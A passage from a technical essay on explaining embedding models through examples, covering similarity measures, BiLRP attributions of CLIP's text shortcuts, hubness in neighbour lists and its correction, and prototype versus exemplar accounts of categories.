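| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
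| Influence functions | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Dot product of loss gradients | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The percentages are averages, and those for hidden layers exclude the logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers, so it is fairer to compare the measures on a single network. With a network trained on MNIST digits, distance in the last hidden layer found an example with the right label 99% of the time, and distance between raw pixels did so 93% of the time. The raw-pixel measure doesn't use the network, so a high rate of matching labels isn't evidence that the examples reflect what the network learned.

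Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that the examples reflect what the model learned. For Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer, the correlation was .05 with one network trained on CIFAR-10 but .62 on Segment, a small set of image measurements. Hanawa and colleagues still counted the measure as passing. Even a correlation of zero shows only that the scores depend on the weights, which would also be true of a program that turned the weights into arbitrary scores.

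Dot products did badly because they favour long vectors. Suppose the input is at (1, 0) and the pool contains one example at (1, 0) and another at (3, 10). The first matches the input exactly, but its dot product with the input is 1, while the second's is 3. In the experiments, influence functions and the dot product of gradients kept selecting the same few training images, known as hubs, which had very long vectors, whatever the class of the input. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores vector length.

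The cosine of gradients did best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it, but much of its success comes from the labels. In a logistic regression, this measure equals cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′), where x is an example's input and r is the model's error on it, meaning the predicted probability of each label, minus 1 for the example's own label. With two labels, the first factor is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. The second factor can't be negative if the inputs contain no negative numbers, as with pixel brightness. An example whose label differs therefore can't outrank one whose label matches.

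Only part of this work carries over to models trained without labels. The randomisation test works unchanged on an encoder. The identical-class test has no direct equivalent, because an encoder predicts no label. The subclass test also loses its purpose, because merging labels doesn't affect an encoder trained without them. Crabbé and van der Schaar showed how to take gradients of an unsupervised loss, but those gradients don't depend on labels, so the 99.6% doesn't show how well their cosine would work. Long vectors are still a problem whenever someone ranks neighbours by dot product.

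### In what respect the examples are alike

A viewer can pass the hidden-input test without knowing what the model responds to. If every photograph with a blue background was also taken at midday, someone who looks only at the shadows will predict the clusters correctly.

The underlying problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1972, is that any two things share countless properties, so calling them similar means nothing until someone says in what respect. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) gives the example of a listener who is told that John is similar to Bill and may have no idea what this means until the speaker adds that both are keen chess players.

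The respects in which people compare things also vary. In one experiment that Medin and colleagues describe, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when told to think of them as pets. Five-year-olds typically say that a cloud is like a sponge because both are round and fluffy, while adults say that both hold water and give it back later. Young children also rely more on shape when asked to find "another wug" than when asked to find "another one". If adults respond in the same way, labeling a cluster with a noun could make viewers look for a shared shape that the model doesn't use.

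Medin and colleagues nevertheless defend similarity as a scientific idea, because comparison fixes, in systematic ways, the respects in which things are judged similar. That defence creates a difficulty for explanation by example. The respects that viewers notice through their own comparison may not be the ones that affect the embedding, which depend on the encoder's weights.

When an analyst suspects that a model groups examples by a particular property, the examples' neighbours can help to test this. Images of tissue, for instance, carry traces of the hospital's stains and scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examines the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and computes an index by dividing the number that share its biological class by the number that share its medical centre. Neighbours that share both can't show which property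 mattered, so a newer version of the index, used in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), counts only neighbours that share exactly one.

The older ratio and the newer index can give very different results. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of the 50 neighbours share both class and centre, 6 share only the class, 12 share only the centre, and 2 share neither. The older ratio is 36/42, or 0.86, which suggests that class and centre matter about equally. The newer index counts only the 18 neighbours that share one but not the other. It is 6/18, or 0.33, because 12 of them share the centre. PathoROB, the benchmark that introduced this index, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Such a check is possible only if someone has thought of the property and recorded it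 for every image.

### Similar for the wrong reasons

Feature attribution can reveal a property that nobody suspected. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from a model's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it until it reaches the pixels. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) extends this to the dot product of two embeddings. The extension, BiLRP, divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each input:

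- Σₖ LRP(φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(φₖ(x′)),

where φₖ is the k-th number in the embedding and ⊗ multiplies every feature's share in one input by every feature's share in the other. Suppose one number in the embedding responds only to printed text and another only to the lungs. If two X-rays have embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1), their similarity is 7, of which 6 comes from the text in both images and 1 from the lungs. The neighbour list would show only that the X-rays are close.

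Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found this kind of problem in real models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner. The researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, and examined pairs of chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19. The model correctly represented the X-rays as similar, but it did so because of text-like annotations on both images. PubMedCLIP is a specialised version of CLIP, a general model of images and captions. It inherited this reliance on annotations from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin.

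They also trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID-19. Its accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. But the images came from two collections, and only one contained positive images. Within that collection, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images. The researchers attribute this weaker performance to the embedding's reliance on text.

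That explanation is plausible, but the mixture of collections could account for much of the result. The test set had 70 positive images, 25 negative images from the same collection, and 45 negative images from the other. A rule that called everything from the first collection positive would score 82.1% without using any medical information. The 40% is also only about 10 of 25 images.

Their experiments with ordinary photographs provide better evidence. They trained classifiers on embeddings from CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learns in much the same way as SimCLR. One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the other was to distinguish 16 kinds of fish. According to BiLRP, CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while the other two models matched them by the trucks themselves. In the fish photographs, all three models responded to the people and not to the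 fish. The researchers then added a logo to every truck photograph and, for the fish task, kept only the photographs with people in them.

| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish, only with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

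The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and hardly affected the other models, as expected from the attributions. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy on photographs with the logo rose to 85.0%. This is strong evidence that CLIP relied on text, because it comes from changing the model rather than only from examining its attributions. The fish result is less clear for SimCLR, which lost 3.6 points, because the network trained with labels also lost 2.0 and photographs with people may be harder. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points.

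Kauffmann and colleagues trace these shortcuts mainly to the training methods. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text and faces are useful clues for this. People wrote those captions, so CLIP is a less pure case of learning without labels. The shortcuts work for the training task, and they would also make a neighbour list from the same model look sensible.

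### Which features put an input in its cluster

Attribution can also explain why an input belongs to a cluster. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, point out that a few typical members don't show which features made them typical. They rewrite k-means as a neural network that produces exactly the same cluster assignments, so that LRP can trace each assignment back to the input.

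The rewriting takes two steps. Let μₐ be the average of cluster a and μₖ the average of a rival cluster k. For an input x, the margin in favour of a is

- hₖ = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μₐ‖² = 2(μₐ − μₖ) · x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μₐ‖².

The squares of x cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what an ordinary neural network layer computes. A second layer takes a slightly smoothed minimum of the margins, because whether x belongs to the cluster depends on the nearest competing cluster. No retraining is needed, even if the clusters are in an embedding space. In that case, the encoder's layers come first, and LRP continues through them to the pixels.

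Suppose two features measure the blueness of the background and the size of the antlers. A photograph at (3, 2) belongs to a cluster whose average is (4, 2), and the only other cluster has an average of (0, 2). The margin, which is the difference between the squared distances, is 9 − 1 = 8. The photograph matches its cluster's average exactly on antlers, so a viewer comparing it with typical members might well conclude that the antlers explain the assignment. But both clusters have the same average antler size, so the weight on antlers is 2 × (2 − 2) = 0 and the whole margin comes from the background.

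In a demonstration on MNIST digits, the attributions for a 3 highlighted two empty areas on its left that, if filled in, would turn it into an 8. The researchers had fixed the clusters to match the ten digits, so the demonstration shows how the method works but not what an unsupervised model learned.

In a test on messages from 20 internet newsgroups, the clusters formed without that constraint. Only 45% of the messages matched the main newsgroup of their cluster, which would usually count as a poor result. But in two messages from different newsgroups that ended up in the same cluster, the method highlighted "evidence" along with words such as "court" and "warrant". CLIP had labeled garbage trucks correctly for a bad reason, but this cluster seems to have had a reasonable theme even though it cut across the newsgroups.

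Highlighted words can also seem plausible without reflecting what the model learned, and the researchers show only a few messages. They tested the attributions on digits by replacing pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the evidence for the cluster fell. Their method beat two fast alternatives but lost to two slower ones, which had an advantage because they used the same reference images as the test. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that BiLRP is also limited because it approximates the model's computations as linear. The best check is to change the feature and see whether the result changes, which worked for CLIP.

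### Describing an embedding without claiming a mechanism

Dodge objects that similar cases properly explain only models that work by nearest neighbours or something close to it. He is asking for soundness, meaning that an explanation should contain nothing but the truth. In an aside he also seems to accept k-means, though it compares an input with cluster averages rather than with individual members.

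He also argues that examples describe a decision without justifying it or showing how the system reached it. He compares them to the bank robber Willie Sutton's explanation that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. He considers distance an unreliable guide too, because a small step near a boundary can change the decision, while a much larger step elsewhere may change nothing. The data may also omit an important feature. If a car insurer's records leave out drivers' attitudes to risk, adding that feature could change which drivers are most alike.

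A neighbour list shows distances between embeddings, and presenting one doesn't require any claim about how the encoder computed those embeddings. Poché and colleagues describe a similar separation for classifiers, in which a separate case-based system, sometimes called a twin, retrieves the examples and the original model stays as it is. Presenting the examples then implies that they are a good guide to the model's behaviour, which the hidden-input test can check.

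This reply also partly answers the point about missing data. A clustering program that receives only embeddings can't use anything the embeddings leave out, so missing information can't make the examples wrong about the program's groups, though it can still mislead someone who draws conclusions about the drivers themselves. The point about boundaries still holds, because an input near the edge of one cluster may have its nearest neighbours in another. A display can address this by showing the closest members of both clusters and their distances from the input.

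A sound explanation can still be uninformative. In the Clever Hans study, Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a model that looks for defects in products such as bottles and pills. It scores each photograph by its distance in pixels from the nearest training photographs, all of which show products without defects. A list of those photographs would meet Dodge's standard, since the model does compare the new image with them. But the list would not reveal what attribution showed, which is that part of the score came from fine, irrelevant background detail.

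Many tiny differences can add up to a large distance. For example, if each of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph differed by 0.05, the squared distance would grow by about 125, while a defect that changed 100 pixels by 1 would add only 100. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already traced such errors mainly to the structure of the models rather than their data.

When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed away fine detail, all the distances fell. The share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, dropped from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring every photograph before measuring the distances raised the score to 0.93.

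## When the category is organised around an average

A list of neighbours can explain a category badly even when its distances match the model's. One cause is that the members resemble one another only through their average, and no member lies near it. This can be the usual arrangement in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, although it looks odd on a line, as with the members at 0 and 4 whose mean is 2.

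### Why the members are far from one another

Suppose every member of a category lies at distance r from the category's mean, and the directions from the mean to the members are all perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two members is r² + r², so they are about 1.41r apart. Each member is therefore closer to the mean than to any other member.

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) show this in *GICDM* for points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The cosine of the angle between two such points, measured from the centre, averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√m in m dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions that is about 0.03, so the angle is typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle. The points also lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, about 32 ± 0.7 times the standard deviation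 of a single coordinate.

Real embeddings are less extreme, because their coordinates depend on one another. If the directions from the mean to two members had a cosine of 0.5, the members would be r apart, the same as their distance from the mean. An analyst can check how close a category is to the extreme case by comparing each member's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the mean.

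In the extreme case, a neighbour list is close to arbitrary. All the candidates are about 1.41r from the input, so tiny differences decide which ones appear. Lopez Fune described this instability. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates how similar distances can be with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. Most are around 25 and none is below 20.

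The viewer also sees mostly what is peculiar to each listed member. Each member is the mean plus a deviation, and perpendicular deviations have nothing in common. One photograph of a deer might differ from the average because it includes a fence, and another because it includes falling snow, while the photograph being explained has neither.

Showing more members helps, because their deviations partly cancel. The sum of k perpendicular deviations of length r has length r√k, so the average of k members lies r/√k from the mean. That is 0.5r for 4 members and 0.2r for 25. But the viewer has to average the members mentally, which is hard with 25 photographs.

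Choosing exemplars so that every member lies within a radius ε of one works especially badly here. With 100 members and any ε below 1.41r, no member covers another, so the cover needs all 100 as exemplars. At ε = 1.41r a single exemplar is enough, but any member would do equally well. An input added exactly at the mean would lie r from every member, so it would cover the whole category alone for any ε of at least r.

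### Hubs

The central input would also come first in every other member's neighbour list, which makes it a hub. An input can be a hub without being at the centre. If one member is 0.9r from the mean and all the others are at distance r, it is 1.35r from each of them. That is only 5% closer than they are to each other, but it is enough to make it every other member's nearest neighbour.

Researchers measure this with the k-occurrence of an input, Nₖ(x), which is the number of other inputs that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average k-occurrence is always k, so if some inputs appear in very many lists, others must appear in few or none. The latter are antihubs. A common summary is the skewness of the k-occurrences over all n inputs:

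- skewness = (1/n) Σᵢ ((Nₖ(xᵢ) − mean) / standard deviation)³

The skewness of the counts is 0 when they are spread symmetrically and grows as a few inputs take up more of the places. With k = 1, the central input of the 100 members has a count of 100, one member has a count of 1, and the other 99 have 0, which gives a skewness of 9.9.

Salvy and colleagues measured hubs in DINOv2 and DINOv3, two widely used image models trained without labels. Instead of skewness, they reported how many times more often than average the most frequent 1% of images appear in lists of five neighbours, and what share of images never appear. Without hubs, the first figure would be slightly above 2 and the second below 1%.

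| Images | DINOv2: top 1% | DINOv2: never listed | DINOv3: top 1% | DINOv3: never listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.5 | 14% | 9.0 | 24% |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.8 | 12% | 10.1 | 26% |
| ImageNet | 4.4 | 10% | 8.0 | 20% |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | 5.8 | 13% | 9.0 | 23% |

For DINOv3 and the faces, 1% of the images fill about 10% of the places in the lists, and about a quarter of the images would never serve as an example. Training with labels doesn't prevent this: for VGG16, an older network trained with labels, 1% of the bedroom images fill 16.6% of the places, and 31% would never serve as an example.

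Text embeddings can have the same problem, depending on the texts. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested four ready-made sentence-embedding models. With ten neighbours, the skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on messages from 20 newsgroups but only about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers. In the embeddings they examined most closely, some of the largest hubs were blank texts. The newsgroup collection contains 268 texts that are empty or contain only spaces, and ten of these each appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists.

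Salvy and colleagues trace hubs to differences in density. An input's nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction where the data are denser, which in a single bell-shaped cloud is towards the centre. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no denser side and produce no hubs, even in many dimensions. Neither deleting the hubs nor using a larger example pool helps. If the hubs are deleted, the next most central inputs become hubs instead. Cosine distance in effect moves all the embeddings onto a sphere, but doesn't spread them evenly over it. It lowered the figure for the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0 on average.

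A hub is a poor explanation of a single input because it would also appear in the lists of many unrelated inputs. It may represent the category as a whole well, since it often lies closer to the mean than other members do. The blank messages show why someone has to look at a hub before using it this way.

Some hubs also reflect something the model has learned. When a language model predicts the next token, the tokens it rates most likely can be treated as the neighbours of the preceding text. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni found that the extreme hubs among these neighbours were common tokens such as "the" and the comma. On one collection of text, a model called Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% otherwise. The researchers advise against correcting for these hubs. Neighbour lists, however, use distances between a model's internal representations. There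 the researchers found hubs with no such justification, and they recommend correcting for them.

Decades earlier, the psychologists Tversky, Rinott and Newman (1983) studied the same count in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*. They considered how many points have a given point as their nearest neighbour, which is the k-occurrence for k = 1, and measured a data set's "centrality" by averaging the squared counts. Centrality is 1 if every point is the nearest neighbour of exactly one other, and 99 for the 100 members plus an input at their mean.

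Researchers have explored centrality as a check on multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances match how similar people judge the items to be. The check works because, ties aside, a point on a flat map can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others, so centrality can't exceed 5. A two-dimensional picture of an embedding space has the same limit, so it can't reproduce a strong hub, however good the mapping method.

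### What correcting for hubs takes away

Most corrections make inputs in dense regions harder to reach. In one that Salvy and colleagues describe, m(x) is the average distance from x to its K nearest neighbours, and the corrected distance is

- d′(x, y) = d(x, y) / √(m(x) · m(y)),

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the order. A central input has close neighbours and a small m, so the division increases its distances relative to everyone else's. The iterative version, which Hervé Jégou and colleagues developed for image search, repeats the step until m is the same for every input. It was the best of the seven methods that Salvy and colleagues compared, on all 17 combinations of model and data. On average it cut the figure for the top 1% from 8.8 to 1.7 and the share of images never listed from 20% to almost zero.

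That success is a problem for a category organised around an average. In the example of the 100 members with an input at their mean, and with K set to 5, the central input is initially 71% as far from a member as another member is. One round of correction raises this to 82%, and repeating the step raises it to 100%. This removes the hub, but it also removes any sign that the category has a centre and that this input occupies it.

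The correction has other costs:

- It needs the distance between every pair of inputs, which means about 50 million distances for 10,000 inputs.
- The corrected distances can violate the triangle inequality, so two inputs that are both close to a third may be far from each other.
- A new input that resembles nothing in the pool can end up at an ordinary distance from its neighbours, because the method assumes that it belongs there. Salvy and colleagues had to add a filter to catch such cases.
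- Some methods need careful tuning. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that the best setting for one popular method changed with the set of queries used to estimate the hubs.

Whether the corrected neighbours are more sensible depends on how bad the hubs were. In Nielsen and Hansen's experiments, the best combination of corrections reduced the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 7% to 9% on the newsgroup messages, for example from 29.5% to 27.2% with one model. It made almost no difference on the other two collections, where there was little hubness to remove. Nielsen and Hansen suspect that in such cases the correction harms the structure the model has learned more than it helps.

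A corrected list, even if more sensible, no longer reflects the encoder's own distances. It is better to show the original neighbours with each one's k-occurrence beside it, and offer the corrected list separately. A viewer who sees that the first example also appears in 400 other lists will know not to read much into it.

### Averages and exemplars as predictors of human judgements

Psychologists have used deep embeddings to test whether an average or a set of exemplars better predicts how people categorise photographs. In *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) analysed 302,778 judgements of whether a small photograph showed a bird or a plane. The embeddings came from a network trained with labels. An exemplar model predicted the judgements best, but several prototype models were nearly as accurate.

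Their larger study, *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from 2,570 people. Each person sorted 200 photographs into ten named categories, which gave about 50 judgements per photograph. The researchers fitted prototype and exemplar models to five kinds of representation: raw pixels, hand-designed features, embeddings from an unsupervised network called BiGAN, and embeddings from two networks trained with labels.

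The choice of representation mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. With the better of the two labelled networks, the best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer about 2 percentage points more often than the exemplar model. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) claimed in their preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, that prototype models outperform exemplar models. The published version claims only that the two perform comparably, which fits the results better.

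Three details limit how far this applies to unsupervised models. The successful prototype models learned from the human judgements how much weight to give each dimension, and the plain version, which measures only the distance to each average, did worse than the network's own output. The labelled networks had also learned to separate these ten categories with flat boundaries, which suits prototypes, though the researchers point out that the two kinds of model also did about equally well on pixels and hand-designed features, which weren't trained to separate the categories. The BiGAN embeddings, the only ones that a deep network had learned without labels, predicted people's judgements poorly with either kind of model.

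The researchers also simulated artificial categories. When the categories had complicated shapes and few dimensions, exemplar models began to outperform prototype models as the number of training examples grew. With many dimensions and many examples, the two kinds of model did equally well. This may be why exemplar models won so often in the laboratory, where psychologists mostly used simple stimuli with a few dimensions. The pattern doesn't hold for all natural images, though. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) cites work in which exemplar models succeeded with photographs of rocks, described using people's similarity judgements.

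Part of the agreement follows from the formulas. For a category with n members and mean μ,

- (1/n) Σᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + V,

where V is the members' average squared distance from μ. If similarity falls slowly with squared distance, summing it over all the members gives nearly the same information as the average on the left. Between two categories of equal size and spread, the exemplar model then prefers the one with the closer mean, exactly as a prototype model would. A good fit for an exemplar model is therefore not evidence against an average unless its sensitivity is high enough for individual members to matter.

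A category may also have several centres. Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, replaced the last layer of two image networks with a set of centres for each category, and trained the centres together with the rest of the network on CIFAR-10 labels. A network with one centre per category is a prototype model. They treat a network with 5,000 centres per category, one for each training photograph, as an exemplar model. They measured how well each network's probabilities matched the spread of human answers, which were not part of the training data. The table gives the averages over ten training runs for the better network.

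| Last layer | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Error in predicting human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3% | 0.78 |
| One centre per category | 92.3% | 0.55 |
| Several centres per category | 92.5% | 0.45 |
| 5,000 centres per category | 92.1% | 0.57 |

About 10 centres per category predicted people best, and about 25 gave the highest accuracy. The comparison slightly favours using several centres, because Singh and colleagues tried many numbers of centres and reported the best result. With the other network, one centre and several centres tied at 0.72. The 5,000 centres could also move away from the embeddings of real photographs during training. Still, the result is a reason to try a handful of averages per category before giving up on averages.

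All of these experiments predict human judgements about categories that people had already named. An encoder can group photographs around averages even if people classify the same photographs by comparing them with remembered examples, and the reverse is also possible. To explain the encoder, an analyst has to test both accounts on the encoder's own groups.

### Testing whether a learned category has a meaningful average

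The first thing to check is how the groups were made, because the clustering method can guarantee a perfect score whatever the encoder has learned. If k-means made them, the nearest average predicts them perfectly by definition. Single-linkage clustering favours the nearest neighbour instead. It joins any two inputs closer than some threshold and keeps extending the chain, so an input's nearest neighbour is always in the same group unless the input is alone.

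A fairer test forms the groups with a method that doesn't favour the rule being tested. If single-linkage clustering finds groups that the nearest-average rule also predicts well, their organisation around averages is a real property of the embeddings. A sparse autoencoder's features also provide groups without a clustering program, but they aren't entirely neutral, because a simple feature activates for inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and the nearest-average rule draws flat boundaries too.

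The comparison itself is simple:

1. Remove one input from its group.
2. Recalculate the group's average without it.
3. Predict its group from the nearest average, and again from the nearest remaining input.
4. Repeat for every input, and count the cases in which only one of the two predictions is right.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used this procedure on a language model's representations of 962 concepts. Its 23 categories came from people, so it tested whether the model's representations support human categories. Using the model's own groups instead would test how the model organises its inputs.

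Suppose, hypothetically, that the test on 1,000 inputs gives these results.

| | Nearest input right | Nearest input wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest average right | 880 | 70 |
| Nearest average wrong | 20 | 30 |

The average is right 95% of the time and the nearest input 90% of the time. The two rules are both right or both wrong on 910 inputs, so only the other 90 help us compare them. The average is right on 70 of those 90, far more than the 45 or so we would expect if the rules were equally accurate.

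The perpendicular arrangement would produce a result like this. If two categories had 100 members each, with bell-shaped scatter in 512 dimensions and means 0.32r apart, assigning new members to the category with the nearest average would misplace fewer than one in 1,000. Assigning them to the category of the nearest existing member would misplace roughly 8%, because the small difference between the categories gets lost in the scatter of individual distances. If the nearest input works better than the nearest average, the category probably has separate parts or a stretched shape, and showing its average would mislead people.

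This test can't detect a lone exception. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Smith and Minda in which one category had the prototype 000000 and the other 111111, but the item 111101 belonged to the first category. Once we remove that item from its group, its nearest average and nearest neighbour are both in the other category, so both rules get it wrong. Inputs that both rules misplace, like the 30 in the table, are worth looking at individually.

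### Showing people an average

When the test points to an average, the simplest display combines central and peripheral members. The central ones come as close to the average as real inputs can, and the peripheral ones keep viewers from mistaking details of the central ones for requirements of the category. Each should be labelled with its distance from the mean, because even the most central members may be far from it. If the closest member is 95% as far from the mean as the typical member, for example, no real input represents the average well.

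Choosing the members as a set also helps, because their deviations from the mean can cancel. The members at 0 and 4 are each a poor guide to a mean of 2, but their average is 2. MMD-critic with a very wide kernel chooses members this way, which was a drawback for the sevens but is what the analyst wants here. In the fully perpendicular case, no deviations cancel exactly, and the set's average gets closer to the mean only as the set grows.

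Viewers also need to see how the members vary. An analyst can find the directions in which the members differ most and show a row of real inputs for each direction, ordered from one end to the other. If brightness changes along the first row while the woodland stays, the viewer can rule out brightness as the common property. The analyst should label each row with its share of the total variation. If the category had 100 members, all perpendicular to one another, the best direction would account for only about 1% of the variation, and a few more rows could not summarise the rest.

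If the model has a decoder, it can turn the average embedding into a picture, which shows the centre directly. The picture may be unrealistic, because the decoder may never have received an embedding from that region during training. In the bell-shaped cloud with 1,024 dimensions, the points lie about 32 units from the centre, and the standard deviation of that distance is only 0.7. The centre is therefore about 45 standard deviations away from where a typical point lies. An average can also mix alternatives that never occur together. For example, a decoder might draw the average of plain and crossed sevens as a seven with a faint half-crossbar.

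Running the decoded picture back through the encoder partly checks whether it represents the average. If its embedding is far from the average, the picture doesn't represent it and shouldn't appear in the display. If the embedding is close, the picture should still be labelled as synthetic and shown beside a few real members. Models such as SimCLR have no decoder, so someone would have to train one separately, and details in its pictures could come from the new decoder instead of the encoder.

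The hidden-input test can show which of these displays works better. If people predict the model's groups better from decoded averages than from the same number of real members, the averages are worth showing, even if they look less natural.

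## When categories contain other categories

Every terrier is also a dog and an animal, so ten photographs of terriers illustrate all three categories equally well. Someone who sees only these photographs can't tell how wide the category is. This problem arises whenever an encoder forms narrow groups inside wider ones. It remains even if every example belongs to the category and every distance is correct.

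### Levels and trees

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats each object as a set of features. If objects a and b have the feature sets A and B, their similarity is

- θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A),

where A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β set how much each part counts. Ten terriers share the build of a terrier, but they also share a dog's muzzle and an animal's eyes. An eleventh terrier would have all of these features too. Only an example that lacks some of them can show which ones the category requires.

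People who see an example often choose the level of category themselves. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people who see a picture of a terrier usually call it a dog, not a terrier or an animal. They called this middle level the basic level. They proposed that people prefer it because dogs resemble one another closely and differ clearly from cats and horses, whereas animals in general have much less in common and terriers differ only slightly from other dogs. An encoder trained without labels may separate terriers from poodles much more sharply than people do, or hardly at all, so the level that comes naturally to a viewer isn't evidence about the model's categories.

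Distances between embeddings are better evidence. *Extended Similarity Trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) describes the simplest hierarchy, an ultrametric tree, in which the two larger distances among any three items are equal. Two terriers and a cat fit this rule if the cat is equally far from both terriers and the terriers are closer to each other than to the cat. In a drawing of the tree, the items are the tips of the branches, and the distance between two items is the height at which their branches join.

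### What ten neighbours leave out

Suppose an encoder has embedded 300 photographs of dogs, cats and birds. Each of these superordinate categories contains four subordinate ones, such as terriers and poodles, with 25 photographs apiece. Each embedding is the sum of a part for the superordinate category, with length 1.41, and parts for the subordinate category and the individual photograph, each with length 1. All these parts are perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance between two photographs is twice the sum of the squared lengths of the parts in which they differ.

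| Compared with one terrier | Parts that differ | Distance | Number of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other terriers | Photograph | √2 = 1.41 | 24 |
| Other dogs | Photograph, subordinate | √4 = 2 | 75 |
| Cats and birds | All three | √8 = 2.83 | 200 |

This picture is simplified, but something like it may occur in real models. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) cites evidence that language models represent such a concept with one direction for whether it is present and a small subspace in which its different kinds occupy different positions.

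The ten nearest neighbours of a terrier are all terriers. Its 50 nearest neighbours are the 24 other terriers and 26 dogs of other kinds, and its 99 nearest are all the other dogs. The category "dog" exists in this embedding space, because every dog is closer to every other dog than to any cat or bird. But an analyst who looks only at the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) won't see that category, whichever of the 300 photographs they start from.

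By one measure, "dog" is a more distinct category than "terrier". The nearest photographs outside the terriers are 1.41 times as far from a terrier as the other terriers are. The nearest photographs outside the dogs are 1.52 times as far from that terrier as the average dog is (2.83 against 1.86). A short list of the terrier's nearest neighbours still shows only terriers. Such a list does well on the identical-subclass test of Hanawa and colleagues, which counts an example as correct only if it comes from the narrower class.

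### How group sizes change the level

The subordinate categories in a real example pool are rarely the same size. Suppose the pool contains 100 terriers but still 25 poodles, 25 spaniels and 25 hounds, all at the same distances as before. A terrier's total distance to the other dogs is 99 × 1.41 + 75 × 2, or about 290. A poodle's is 24 × 1.41 + 150 × 2, or about 334. The medoid of all the dogs is therefore a terrier, and someone who sees only that terrier under the heading "group 1" has no reason to think the group also includes poodles.

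Only the number of terrier photographs has changed, and the encoder is the same. The average also moves. With equal numbers, it lies 0.87 from the centre of each subordinate category, but now it lies 0.49 from the centre of the terriers and 1.05 from each of the others. Random examples are somewhat better than the medoid, but ten random dogs would include about six terriers on average, and about one time in five they would include no spaniels.

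Giving each subordinate category equal weight removes the advantage. If we add a dog's average distances to the four kinds, instead of its distances to all the individual dogs, a terrier scores 7.40 and a poodle 7.36, which is nearly a tie. K-medoids also works if the analyst asks for four representatives, because the best choice is one dog of each kind. With three, one kind would be missing and the display would look just as complete. Both solutions require the analyst to find the subordinate categories first.

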